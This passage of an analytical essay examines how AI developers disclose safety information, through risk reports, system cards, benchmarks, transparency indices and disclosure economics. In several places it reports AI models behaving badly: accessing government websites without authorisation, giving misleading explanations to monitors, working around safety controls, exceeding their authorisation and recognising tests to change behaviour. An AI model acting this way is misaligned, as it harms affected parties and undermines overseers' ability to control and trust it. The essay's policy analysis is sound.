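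Anthropic's risk reports cover all its models at the time of publication, and argue for an overall level of risk based on how the models' abilities, the possible routes to harm and the safeguards fit together. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. Readers can check whether the reasoning is consistent and whether the rating changes between reports, but they have to take most of the facts about internal systems on trust. A risk report also goes out of date quickly. The August report described the situation as of 15 July, and Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September. Anthropic uses each system card to explain how the new model changes the latest risk report's assessment, so readers need both documents.

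A safety case is a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil, and a company prepares the case before the decision it is meant to support. The main claim depends on narrower claims, each with its own evidence. A developer might argue that its product won't help anyone make a pathogen because a filter blocks such requests, the filter withstood 1,000 hours of attack by experts, and staff close the accounts of people who keep trying. A critic can look for the weakest step, which here might be the assumption that attackers don't open new accounts. This makes a safety case the easiest of the documents to argue with. Developers rarely publish a complete one, though Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 comes close.

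An incident report explains what went wrong, why, and what the company has changed. The evidence is usually a timeline drawn from the company's logs. Victims can check this timeline against their own records, so they can verify it better than readers can verify a system card. But they may not know they are victims until the company tells them.

In June 2026 OpenAI's models accessed four Australian government websites without authorisation during training and evaluation. Australia learned of this only in September, through an email to a public mailbox, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI apologised after the prime minister made a breach public. Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026) adds that OpenAI accessed non-public data and put files on the server, and cites an Axios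 report that the company was investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Most of these may be harmless, but outsiders can't tell, because a company that writes up only its worst incidents also decides which incidents count as the worst.

### What a reader needs in order to judge one score

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard is a checklist that covers which threat the test relates to, how the testers built and scored it, how they elicited the model's best performance, how well the model and any human experts did, and how the developer interpreted the result. It measures only the quality of the reporting, so a poor test could get full marks if the developer described it thoroughly.

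One example is Mythos 5.1's score of 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, both nonprofits, devised the test, which uses multiple-choice questions, including some with images, to measure practical knowledge of virology. Leading models had already saturated most public tests of biological risk, but Epoch AI, a research organisation, counted this one as an exception. The table compares what Anthropic's system card says about the test with what a reader would want under STREAM.

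| What a reader needs | What Anthropic provides | Given or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Type of question and the threat it relates to; earlier system cards for the details | Given, partly by reference |
| Example question | None alongside the result | Missing |
| Trials | Average over all trials, with a 95 percent confidence interval | Uncertainty given |
| Version tested | Final version, according to one passage; an earlier version without safety training for several scores in this group of tests, according to another | Unclear |
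| Elicitation | A note that the updated test supports different thinking and effort settings | Setting used for this score missing |
| Human baseline | Experts' average score, 0.221 | Score given; number of experts and their working conditions missing |
| Threshold | A score counts as "notable" if it at least matches the experts' average | Given, but no score that would rule the danger out |
| Who ran it | Anthropic ran most of its evaluations itself; outsiders devised this one | Mostly given |

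The missing details affect how comparable the model's score is to the experts' score. SecureBio notes that experts often answer only some of the questions in its tests. It also found that two models refused 35 to 90 percent of the questions in two other biology tests, so readers need to know whether the testers counted a refusal as a wrong answer.

Anthropic also disclosed that it had recently updated the software that runs the test, and it published older models' scores from both versions. Claude Mythos 5 beat Claude Opus 5 by 0.59 to 0.55 on the new version but lost by 0.56 to 0.59 on the old one. A gap of a few hundredths between two models therefore means very little. The gap between Mythos 5.1 and the experts is much larger, since the model scored more than two and a half times their average.

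So a reader can be fairly confident that the model beats experts at these questions. Anthropic doesn't claim to know how much the model would help someone in a laboratory. It writes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether the model has reached CB-1, its lower weapons threshold, and applies the safeguards for that threshold anyway. The gaps in the table probably didn't affect the release. They would matter much more if a developer used a score just below the experts' average to argue that a model needed no safeguards.

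### How earlier reports measured up

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. Two analysts graded most of the tests independently, and the companies could object before the grades became final. On each company's best-reported test, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind 5 of 19.

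There were seven criteria that no company met for any test. None gave an example question or a full account of elicitation, and none stated what result would have proved its conclusion wrong. STREAM did not exist when the companies wrote these reports, so the grades don't show that anyone ignored it. But Anthropic's discussion of the virology test in September 2026, a year after the standard came out, still has some of the same gaps.

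Two of the omissions changed what a reader would conclude. OpenAI tested o3 on an easier form of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which the model picks a single answer. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59 percent, so o3 appeared to be no better. SecureBio later tested both models on the form it recommends, which requires identifying every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent to o1's 35 percent. SecureBio published that recommendation after the o3 report, so OpenAI could not have followed it, but a warning that the easier form might not separate the two models would have helped.

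Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from published sources, Gemini outscored the experts on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the other three. The experts had taken the harder version of the virology test. Without this comparison, readers of Google DeepMind's chart would have missed the most worrying result, even if every score in the chart was accurate.

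### Two indices

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company reveals the main sources of its training data or lets outsiders test a model before release. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies revealed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models. Most reported many evaluations, but none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. This overlap matters because a model trained on the answers can score well without having the ability being tested.

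The fall since 2024 is partly due to changes in the method. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford CRFM, the centre behind the project, the team changed the indicators for the first time and made several harder to satisfy. Companies also cooperated less. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report on themselves fell from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025, and the team had to gather the information on six companies itself.

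Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but stopped doing so in 2025. Among the six companies that appear in every edition, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second place in 2023 to the bottom two places by 2025. Five leading companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored in the middle of the table. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

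The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to judge companies' conduct as well as their openness. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. It collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded each company in six areas, choosing their own weights. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

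| Company | Overall grade, summer 2026 | Previous grade, winter 2025 | Information sharing, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D | D- |
| Mistral | F | Not graded | D- |

Four companies did worse than in the winter and only Meta did better. The institute had added two indicators, on handling safety incidents and on military use, which may explain some of the change.

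An index like Stanford's is good at exposing omissions. A journalist can use it to ask why a company withholds something that a rival publishes, or that the company itself published a year earlier. But the index awards points for publishing a figure, whether or not the figure is true. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. Such an index could have given the company full marks for publishing the results. IBM's score of 95 shows that it explains itself unusually well, but not whether its models are safe.

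Expert grades can take quality into account, but the experts still rely mostly on what companies have published or told the institute. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that the four lowest-ranked companies, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, did not answer the institute's survey. Perhaps companies that neglect safety also ignore surveys about it, or perhaps these companies lost credit for undisclosed safety work by not answering. Mistral said the framework does not suit its approach of letting users download and modify its models. The choice of indicators also reflects the institute's own views. Companies earn credit on two of the ten information-sharing indicators by answering the institute's survey and endorsing a statement on superintelligence that it organised.

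### Late and missing reports

In the White House commitments of 2023, companies promised a report on every significant new public release. In spring and summer 2025, developers released three well-known models without one.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March and said that, because the release was experimental, documentation would follow when the model became generally available. A short model card appeared in April. The report that Reed and colleagues graded is dated 27 June, about three months after the public release. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April and said it would not publish a system card because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and published a model card about six weeks later. In the meantime, Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but no results were public.

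Google's explanation would be reasonable if "experimental" meant that only a few testers had access, but a model the public can use can do the same harm whatever its label. OpenAI's explanation is better, since a model that is no more capable than its predecessors is unlikely to cross a new capability threshold. But system cards also cover behaviour, and customers might have learned from a GPT-4.1 card that the model would readily help with harmful requests, as Anthropic found that summer.

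A developer can omit results and still give readers something to consult instead. OpenAI left most results outside biology out of its card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for life scientists, explaining that the model derives from GPT-5.5 and has comparable abilities in other fields. Readers can look up GPT-5.5, but they have to trust OpenAI that the two models are comparable.

### Models that stay inside the company

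A system card normally accompanies a release, so a developer can use a model internally for months without publishing one. This gap is serious because the models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* relays an Axios article, based on more than two dozen sources, about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. Some of the models reportedly hid how they had reached their answers or gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. The account is second-hand and the sources are mostly anonymous, so it is weak evidence about any particular model. However, an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

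The public also learns little about a model that a company decides not to release. OpenAI explained its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra through statements to the press. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what work it had done. Jain described a trade-off in which a model that stays strictly within its limits may also give up too easily on difficult tasks. OpenAI deserves some credit for this useful disclosure, but it included no scores, so other developers can't tell how bad the problem was or whether their own models share it.

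Anthropic's risk reports fill part of the gap because they aren't tied to a release, though a new model can be in use for months before the next report. System cards sometimes cover past internal use as well. Anthropic wrote that monitoring had caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs checked. Readers need the total number of outputs checked to interpret this figure, since 0.01 percent of 100 million would be 10,000 cases. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before, rather than after, a model goes into wide use inside the company.

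### Good reasons to withhold

Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some information. A detailed description of how a company guards its model weights would help a thief, and one of a filter would help someone get around it. A test question about making a pathogen, published with a model's correct answer, could be dangerous by itself. Details of training methods are valuable to competitors. Incident logs can contain customers' conversations or data from an organisation that a model broke into. Test questions also lose their value if they end up in the next model's training data, which is a reason to keep most of them private.

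These reasons justify only some of what developers leave out. Publishing the number of experts in a baseline, or the score that would have changed the developer's mind, would not help anyone build a weapon. Elicitation is a harder case, because a full account of how testers drew out a dangerous ability could teach a malicious user to do the same. A company could still safely say how many hours its testers spent and whether they used a version without safety training. Reed and colleagues point out that readers could learn a good deal from a single test question, redacted if necessary, while the rest of the test stayed private.

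### Giving some readers more than others

The usual approach is staged disclosure, in which the public gets a summary and a smaller group, such as a government institute or an outside evaluator, gets a fuller version. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give the sensitive details to an independent third party and publish its statement about them in the system card.

For one test in the Claude 4 report, Anthropic used 33 private questions about biological weapons. Reed and colleagues could not tell from the description whether these asked for simple facts or for reasoning and planning. The difference matters because a model that can plan is more worrying than one that only recalls facts. A government institute could read all 33 questions and state publicly which kind they were, how difficult they were for experts, and whether the answer key was sound, without publishing the questions.

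The main drawback of confidential review is that the public has to trust the reviewer as well as the developer. Only the chosen reviewers can scrutinize a confidential test, and they may be short of time, whereas anyone can criticize a published one. The public summary can also give a different impression from the full version, as METR found when it compared the public and private texts of Anthropic's section on automated research. And readers can't check whether the company has labeled something "sensitive" when it is merely embarrassing, unless the reviewer is free to tell them.

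Confidential disclosure to governments also depends on someone receiving the information and understanding it. The email about the Australian websites reached the government concerned about three months late, in a mailbox meant for the general public. A developer and an authority can avoid this by agreeing in advance on a named contact, a deadline and what a report must contain.

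## Why disclosure often fails to hold developers to account

Even when a report reaches the right people, disclosure holds a developer to account only if the developer publishes bad results as well as good ones and someone who reads them imposes consequences for the bad ones. Economists have a surprisingly strong argument that companies will publish bad results even when nobody forces them to.

### Why silence should look like bad news

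*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) considers a seller who may stay silent but can't lie. He has a box that could hold from zero to 100 apples, and buyers know he has counted them. If he labels it "at least six apples", it must hold exactly six, because with seven he would have written seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, an unlabeled box must be empty. Buyers therefore assume the worst that the label allows, so the seller does best by stating the true number.

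In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who has many facts about his product and can reveal or conceal each one. He called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

Suppose that the safety of developers' models is spread evenly from 0 to 1, that every developer has tested its model, and that customers pay more for a model they believe to be safer. If nobody publishes, customers assume that each model is average, at 0.5, so every developer above 0.5 gains by publishing its result. The silent developers now average 0.25, so those between 0.25 and 0.5 publish too. The average of the silent group falls to 0.125, then to 0.0625. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a developer at exactly 0 has nothing to gain from publishing.

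Grossman asked what a law requiring disclosure would add to a law against lying, and concluded that it would add nothing in this setting. If AI developers were like his apple seller, governments could prosecute false statements and leave disclosure to the market.

But the argument holds only if several conditions are met at once. The company must have the evidence, and readers must know that it does. Readers must be able to check what the company publishes, and publishing must cost the company little. Readers must also care about the quality in question and pay less for the company's product when it publishes nothing.

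That last requirement is a particular problem for AI safety, because much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the model. A business choosing an AI coding tool has no selfish reason to pay less for one whose developer doesn't disclose whether criminals could use it. It might even pay more for a dangerous model, since one that finds unknown software flaws can help defend a network as well as attack one.

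### Companies that may have nothing to publish

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold forecasts that would move the share price but wouldn't help competitors. His answer, as Smith explains in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, is that investors can't be sure a manager has a forecast, and a manager without one can't prove it. Managers with bad news can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for managers with no news.

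Changing one assumption in the earlier example gives the size of this effect. Now a share q of developers have not tested their models and have no results to publish. The others publish their result only if it is above some level t.

The silent developers then belong to two groups. Those that have not tested make up a share q of all developers, and their models average 1/2. Those that are hiding a result make up a share (1 − q)t, and their models average t/2. The average safety of all silent developers is therefore

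[q/2 + (1 − q)t²/2] / [q + (1 − q)t].

A developer whose result is exactly t must do equally well by publishing and by staying silent, or the dividing line would be somewhere else. So this average must equal t. Multiplying out gives

q + (1 − q)t² = 2qt + 2(1 − q)t², or (1 − q)t² + 2qt − q = 0.

The positive solution is t = (√q − q)/(1 − q), which simplifies to t = √q/(1 + √q).

If a quarter of developers have not tested their models, √q is 0.5 and t is one third. Of 100 developers, 50 publish their results, 25 have no results to publish and 25 hide a result below one third. Customers treat all 50 silent developers as if their models scored 0.33. This overrates the models with hidden results, whose true average is about 0.17, and underrates the untested ones, whose true average is 0.5.

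| Developers that have not tested | Level below which tested developers stay silent | Developers hiding a result | Silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.33 | 25% | 50% |
| 4% | 0.17 | 16% | 80% |
| 1% | 0.09 | 9% | 90% |

A duty to test moves the industry down this table and makes silence stronger evidence of concealment, because fewer silent companies have an innocent explanation. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) gives the general rule that, if companies' policy on what to conceal stays the same, silence is more likely to mean concealment when the company is more likely to have evidence. A duty to test also helps because a company that expects to publish whatever it finds may otherwise prefer not to test.

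The last row shows that even if only one developer in 100 has not tested its model, nine others can still hide bad results by staying silent. Exemptions therefore matter more than their number suggests. If a developer can call a release "experimental", or say that its model is not a frontier model, it has an excuse for silence, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it is hiding a bad result. Requiring developers to publish a dated list of the tests they have run would help and would take little effort, even if the results stayed confidential for a while.

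Readers may also know that a company has evidence without knowing how much. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, a 2019 paper on situations in which a sender can't prove a lack of evidence, gives the example of a trader who hides early losses by claiming a shorter record. A developer that ran 40 tests can similarly report 15 and imply that it ran no others. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) finds that the result approaches full disclosure as readers become more certain how much data the company holds. While readers remain uncertain, they distrust companies with little data even when those companies are telling the truth. For example, they can't distinguish a small developer that could afford only five tests from a large one that ran 40 and is hiding 35.

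Publishing can also harm a developer, for instance by revealing a trade secret. In the example where results are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a developer that loses 0.1 by publishing will do so only if its result beats the silent group's average by at least 0.1. Developers with results below 0.2, a fifth of the total, therefore stay silent even though everyone knows they have tested. In practice, outsiders don't know how much a particular company would lose by publishing. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) models this uncertainty and finds that when the losses are generally small, greater uncertainty about them makes companies less likely to disclose. An agreed list of acceptable reasons for withholding would therefore help by reducing the uncertainty, even if it did not reduce anyone's losses.

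These models leave out some reasons companies publish bad news. Smith notes that managers do so more often than the theory predicts, perhaps because they fear lawsuits or want a reputation for candour. AI developers also publish things that embarrass them, as Anthropic did when it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models.

### Who acts on a safety report

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied disclosure policies on subjects from car safety to toxic chemicals, and described the successful ones as a cycle. A company publishes information, and people use it when they choose what to buy, where to work or how to vote. The company notices that their choices have changed, and improves its product or conduct to win them back. If any step fails, the cycle stops, so a developer may publish a bad result and face no pressure to improve. The cycle works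 only if the information becomes part of a decision that people already make, in a form and at a time that suits them.

Guha and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from this literature. They argue that a disclosure is useful only if its readers can understand it, act on it and verify it. They illustrate the second requirement with cars. Fuel consumption figures help someone choosing between two minivans, but are unlikely to settle the choice between a minivan and a two-seater convertible. A business choosing among a handful of frontier models is often closer to the second situation, because the models differ in price and in what they do well. Guha and colleagues think evaluation results would help such a buyer more than details of the training data, since even researchers can't reliably predict a model's behaviour from what went into it.

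Customers could make better safeguards a condition of a large contract. Amodei says he has sometimes seen customers push companies towards responsible practices, but that is one executive's impression. It is hard to point to a public case of a major customer cancelling a purchase because of something in a system card.

Investors have reacted to disclosures in other industries. When the US government first published data on factories' toxic emissions in 1989, the listed companies in the data lost an average of $4.1 million in market value that day, according to James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995). Investors had reason to expect that heavy polluters would face clean-up costs and lawsuits. An AI developer's risk report gives them less reason to sell, unless they think the risk will cost the company money.

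Insurers could use safety reports to set premiums and charge careless developers more. But the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several insurers, including WR Berkley and Great American, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from their policies. An insurer that excludes a risk has no need to read reports about it, so better reports would not lower the developer's premium.

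There is better evidence that staff respond to their employers' conduct, since safety researchers have resigned over it and recruits ask about it. But employees mostly rely on what they see at work, so their reactions are a poor measure of the effect of published reports. Those who speak to outsiders also risk their jobs, or at least have reason to think so after the dismissals at OpenAI.

Public authorities have reacted most visibly, but what they achieved depended on their powers. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a full safety report. The letter could embarrass the company, but its signatories had no power to order it to do anything. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what it did with users' personal data, found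 the answers completely inadequate, and ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. Like Grossman's buyers, the authority treated an evasive answer as bad news, and it had the legal power to act on it. That case concerned privacy, where Europe already had strict rules. No comparable order has followed a weak report on dangerous capabilities.

Outside critics can influence developers' reports, as METR apparently did with Anthropic's February risk report, but a better argument in a report does not by itself make the model safer.

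### Grades for restaurants and surgeons

For years, restaurant hygiene grades were the favourite example of disclosure that works. Los Angeles County began grading restaurants A, B or C in 1998, and restaurants displayed their grades where customers could see them on the way in. A government inspector had checked the kitchen, and a diner could understand the grade in a second and walk to another restaurant, favourable conditions that disclosure rarely has.

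In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie used the fact that cities in Los Angeles County made the display of restaurant grades compulsory at different times. They compared inspection scores and revenue before and after the change, and compared hospital admissions for food-borne illness in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. Inspection scores rose, and revenue increased by 5.7 percent at restaurants with an A and fell by about 1 percent at those with a C. Admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 percent, so disclosure seemed to have worked at every step, from displaying the grades to improving diners' health.

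Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the question in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), using more hospital data and records of illnesses that doctors must report. They no longer found that grading had reduced illness. Southern California had its largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history shortly before grading began, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. They also applied the original method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading, and found the same "effect".

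The reanalysis concerns illness, so diners may still have preferred restaurants with an A. But higher inspection scores don't necessarily mean cleaner kitchens, because inspectors can be generous to a restaurant that is a point or two short of an A. After grading began, scores bunched at 90, the minimum for an A. So even though the grades were simple, checked and conspicuous, and changed what people bought and how restaurants scored, there is no clear evidence that fewer people fell ill.

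Publishing surgeons' results may have done harm. In the early 1990s, New York and then Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass operations, by hospital and by surgeon. The states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but surgeons could see things about a patient that the formula didn't include.

Surgeons could therefore improve their figures without operating any better. Suppose a surgeon has 100 patients, two of whom are expected to die. Five are much sicker than the official formula indicates. Each of the five has a 20 percent risk of dying, so together they account for one of the two expected deaths. By turning them away, the surgeon cuts the expected death rate from 2 percent to just over 1 percent.

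In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and Satterthwaite looked for this behaviour in the records of elderly US patients from 1987 to 1994. They compared changes in the two states with changes elsewhere. They also followed everyone admitted with a heart attack, including those who had no operation, because surgeons can choose whom they operate on. After publication began, bypass patients in the two states were healthier before surgery, relative to those elsewhere. Their hospital costs in the year before the operation, a measure of how ill they had been, fell by about 4 to 5 percent in comparison.

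Publication also seems to have helped match patients to suitable hospitals. Overall, though, treatment became more expensive and outcomes got worse, especially for sicker patients. Dranove and his co-authors concluded that the report cards had reduced patients' welfare, at least in the short run.

Edward Hannan and colleagues reported in 1994 that New York's death rate from bypass surgery, adjusted for patients' condition, fell from 4.17 percent in 1989 to 2.45 percent in 1992. Some of that improvement was probably real, since hospitals with poor figures had reason to find out why. But the study covered only people who had surgery, so it couldn't measure the harm to those who were refused it.

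When Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein surveyed 474 bypass patients in Pennsylvania for a 1998 study, only 12 percent had known about the state's report on bypass surgery before their operation. Surgeons changed their behaviour anyway, presumably because colleagues, hospitals and newspapers could read the figures. Disclosure can therefore influence a company even if most of the public ignores it, but the company will respond to whatever the figures measure. If outsiders judge an AI developer by the number of dangerous answers its model gives, the developer could improve its figure by blocking all questions about viruses, which would also stop the model from helping people who work on vaccines.

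### Six weaknesses

Critics of transparency often run several complaints together, although the remedies are different.

Selective disclosure means publishing favourable results and withholding unfavourable ones. Suppose luck alone spreads the results of a safety test evenly between 0 and 100. A developer that runs the test once will score 50 on average, but one that runs it nine times and publishes the best result will average 90. Readers can allow for this only if they know how many times the test was run. Medical journals faced a similar problem with drug trials, and since 2005 the leading ones have refused to publish trials that researchers did not register in advance. Developers could also register their tests in advance.

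A company can also limit what it discloses by how it defines its terms. A 2020 presidential order required American federal agencies to publish inventories of their uses of AI. Guha and colleagues report that at most half of the agencies known to use AI published one, and that the border agency left out its face-scanning system because it refused to classify the system as AI.

Disclosure can fail even when a company publishes everything it is asked for, because some claims can't be verified. Grossman contrasted the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world, which is too vague to check. A developer's statement that its safeguards are "adequate" is similarly vague. Precise statements still need someone to check them, and this has been a weakness of the food labels that some people want to imitate with "nutrition labels" for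 AI. American regulators long ago gave up random sampling of food products to test their labels. In 1994 Congress's auditors concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 nutrition labels would depend largely on the food industry, as Guha and colleagues recount.

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that lawmakers should largely stop relying on mandated disclosure to help ordinary people make unfamiliar and complex decisions. Their main complaint is that disclosure overloads people. A single document can be too long to use, and a person can face so many that even short ones go unread. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visitors to software shops' websites for *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014) and found that only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement.

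Ben-Shahar and Schneider think lawmakers like disclosure because it seems cheap and few people object to it, so they keep adding to it when it fails. A system card of more than 200 pages is open to the same criticism, at least as a guide for customers. Too much information also makes selective disclosure easier. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can absorb only a few of the salesman's facts, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A developer can likewise publish everything in an appendix and still choose which results appear in the summary that people read.

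Unlike selective disclosure, gaming the published measure changes the result itself. The surgeons in New York and Pennsylvania could do this by choosing their patients, and a developer can do it by training a model on questions like those in a well-known test. Frontier models can add to the problem by recognising a test and changing their behaviour. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) argues that access to their weights and training logs does not solve this. He contrasts them with COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The company behind COMPAS keeps its method secret, but anyone with statistical training could assess it if a court ordered the company to hand it over. Rost's comparison of six governance arrangements relies on his own ratings, and he offers its patterns as hypotheses.

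Improving a developer's report doesn't give anyone the power to act on it. *Seeing without Knowing* (2016), by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, criticises the belief that people who can see inside a system can therefore control it. Ananny and Crawford warn that if a disclosure reveals wrongdoing and nothing happens, people may become cynical and the exposed company may learn that it can carry on. Under the definition of accountability that Rost uses, outsiders must be able to observe what a company does, and an independent body must be able to demand a justification and impose consequences. Disclosure meets only the first of these requirements. Rost rates the accountability of medical AI devices in the United States as strong because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews them before sale and can recall them or withdraw its authorisation.

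Disclosure can also make conduct worse when the people it informs have no power to act on it. Guha and colleagues cite experiments in which advisers felt freer to give biased advice after they had to reveal a conflict of interest. Their clients found it harder to refuse the advice, because refusing would have suggested distrust. A developer that has published a frank warning about its model may similarly feel that the risk is now the user's responsibility.

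Finally, the harm may come before the report, as it did with tobacco. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the first federal rule came only in 1966 and required just one line on cigarette packets, saying that smoking "may be hazardous". Lawsuits eventually exposed internal documents, and the largest companies settled with American states and territories in 1998, after decades of avoidable illness. AI reports appear much faster, but a system card published on the day of release can't prevent harm that the model caused earlier, while it was in use inside the company. If the damage is irreversible, as with the release of a pathogen, even an honest and complete report would only explain what had happened.

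### Experts who read for everyone else

Defenders of disclosure have a good reply to the complaint that nobody reads these documents. They argue that experts can read them and tell everyone else what matters. Hardly any small investors study a company's accounts, but professional analysts do, and their trading moves the share price, so small investors benefit from that work when they buy. Patients can likewise rely on doctors to interpret technical warnings. By this argument, a 200-page system card is, if anything, too short, because it should contain whatever METR, a government institute or a specialist journalist needs.

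This largely answers Ben-Shahar and Schneider, whose main concern is with ordinary people making decisions alone. Guha and colleagues note a harder objection, which is that financial disclosure relies on more than expert readers. Shareholders with good lawyers can sue over false statements and omissions, and an investor who dislikes what a company reports can sell its shares within seconds. An evaluator who finds a serious flaw in a system card can do neither, and the people at risk from the model can't end their exposure by selling, as an investor can.

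Guha and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether disclosure works without enforcement. A study of international accounting rules found that the benefits of disclosure were concentrated in places that strengthened enforcement at the same time. But when hedge funds had to disclose more, they changed their internal governance and reported more accurately even without action by regulators. Their clients were sophisticated and had their own money at stake. AI developers' disclosures have some sophisticated readers too, but few of them could cost the company much by taking their business elsewhere.

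Expert readers are therefore a remedy for some of the six weaknesses and not others.

| Weakness | What expert readers can do about it |
|---|---|
| Selective disclosure | Spot gaps and ask for the missing results, if they know which tests the company ran |
| Unverifiable claims | Check them, if the company or the law gives them access |
| Overload | Read the full report and summarise it for others |
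| Gaming of the published measure | Devise new tests, though a model that recognises them may still mislead |
| No one with power to respond | Very little, unless the reader is an authority or can persuade one |
| Harm before the report | Nothing, unless they see the evidence before the company acts |

An authority that reads disclosures on the public's behalf has the best chance of closing the gaps in this table, because it can demand missing evidence and act on what it finds. But it still needs a way to discover what a company has left out. In *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose*, Dye (2013) models companies that must by law reveal important information and face penalties if caught withholding it. He assumes they weigh the costs and benefits before deciding whether to comply. On that assumption, a large penalty will not deter a developer that thinks nobody can see what is missing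 from its report.

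## How laws make voluntary promises enforceable

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers write the frameworks themselves, as they had been doing voluntarily, but the state's attorney general can now sue a large developer that fails to publish one, breaks it or lies about it.

### Companies as authors of their own rules

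The law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite set out the theory behind such laws in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). In their model, called enforced self-regulation, each company drafts rules to suit its own operations, and a government agency approves the draft or sends it back. The company's compliance staff look for violations, and the agency checks that they do so properly. If managers overrule the compliance staff, the head of compliance must tell the agency. Courts can punish the company for breaking its own rules. Ayres and Braithwaite thought companies would find cheaper and better-fitting rules than officials could. They also expected some companies to propose rules that were easy to keep, and relied on the agency to reject them.

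*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) explains when governments should let companies write their own rules. If the companies in an industry work in similar ways, a government can require them all to install the same equipment. If it can measure the harm, it can set a limit and let each company decide how to stay below it. When companies differ and the harm is hard to measure, it can instead require each company to study its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them and keep records. AI fits the last case, since developers build their models differently and nobody can directly measure the chance of a catastrophe.

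American juice makers work under a mixture of these methods. Each must analyse the hazards in its own process and write a control plan, but the process must also cut the most dangerous microbes by a factor of 100,000. The government sets the safety standard and lets the maker choose the treatment. No law sets a comparable figure for AI models, so developers largely decide how safe their models have to be as well as how to make them safe.

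Planning duties can have an effect even without such a figure. Lori Bennear found in a 2007 study that factories in American states that required pollution planning cut their toxic releases more than factories elsewhere, although at least one of those states, Massachusetts, did not require companies to carry out their plans.

### California's SB 53

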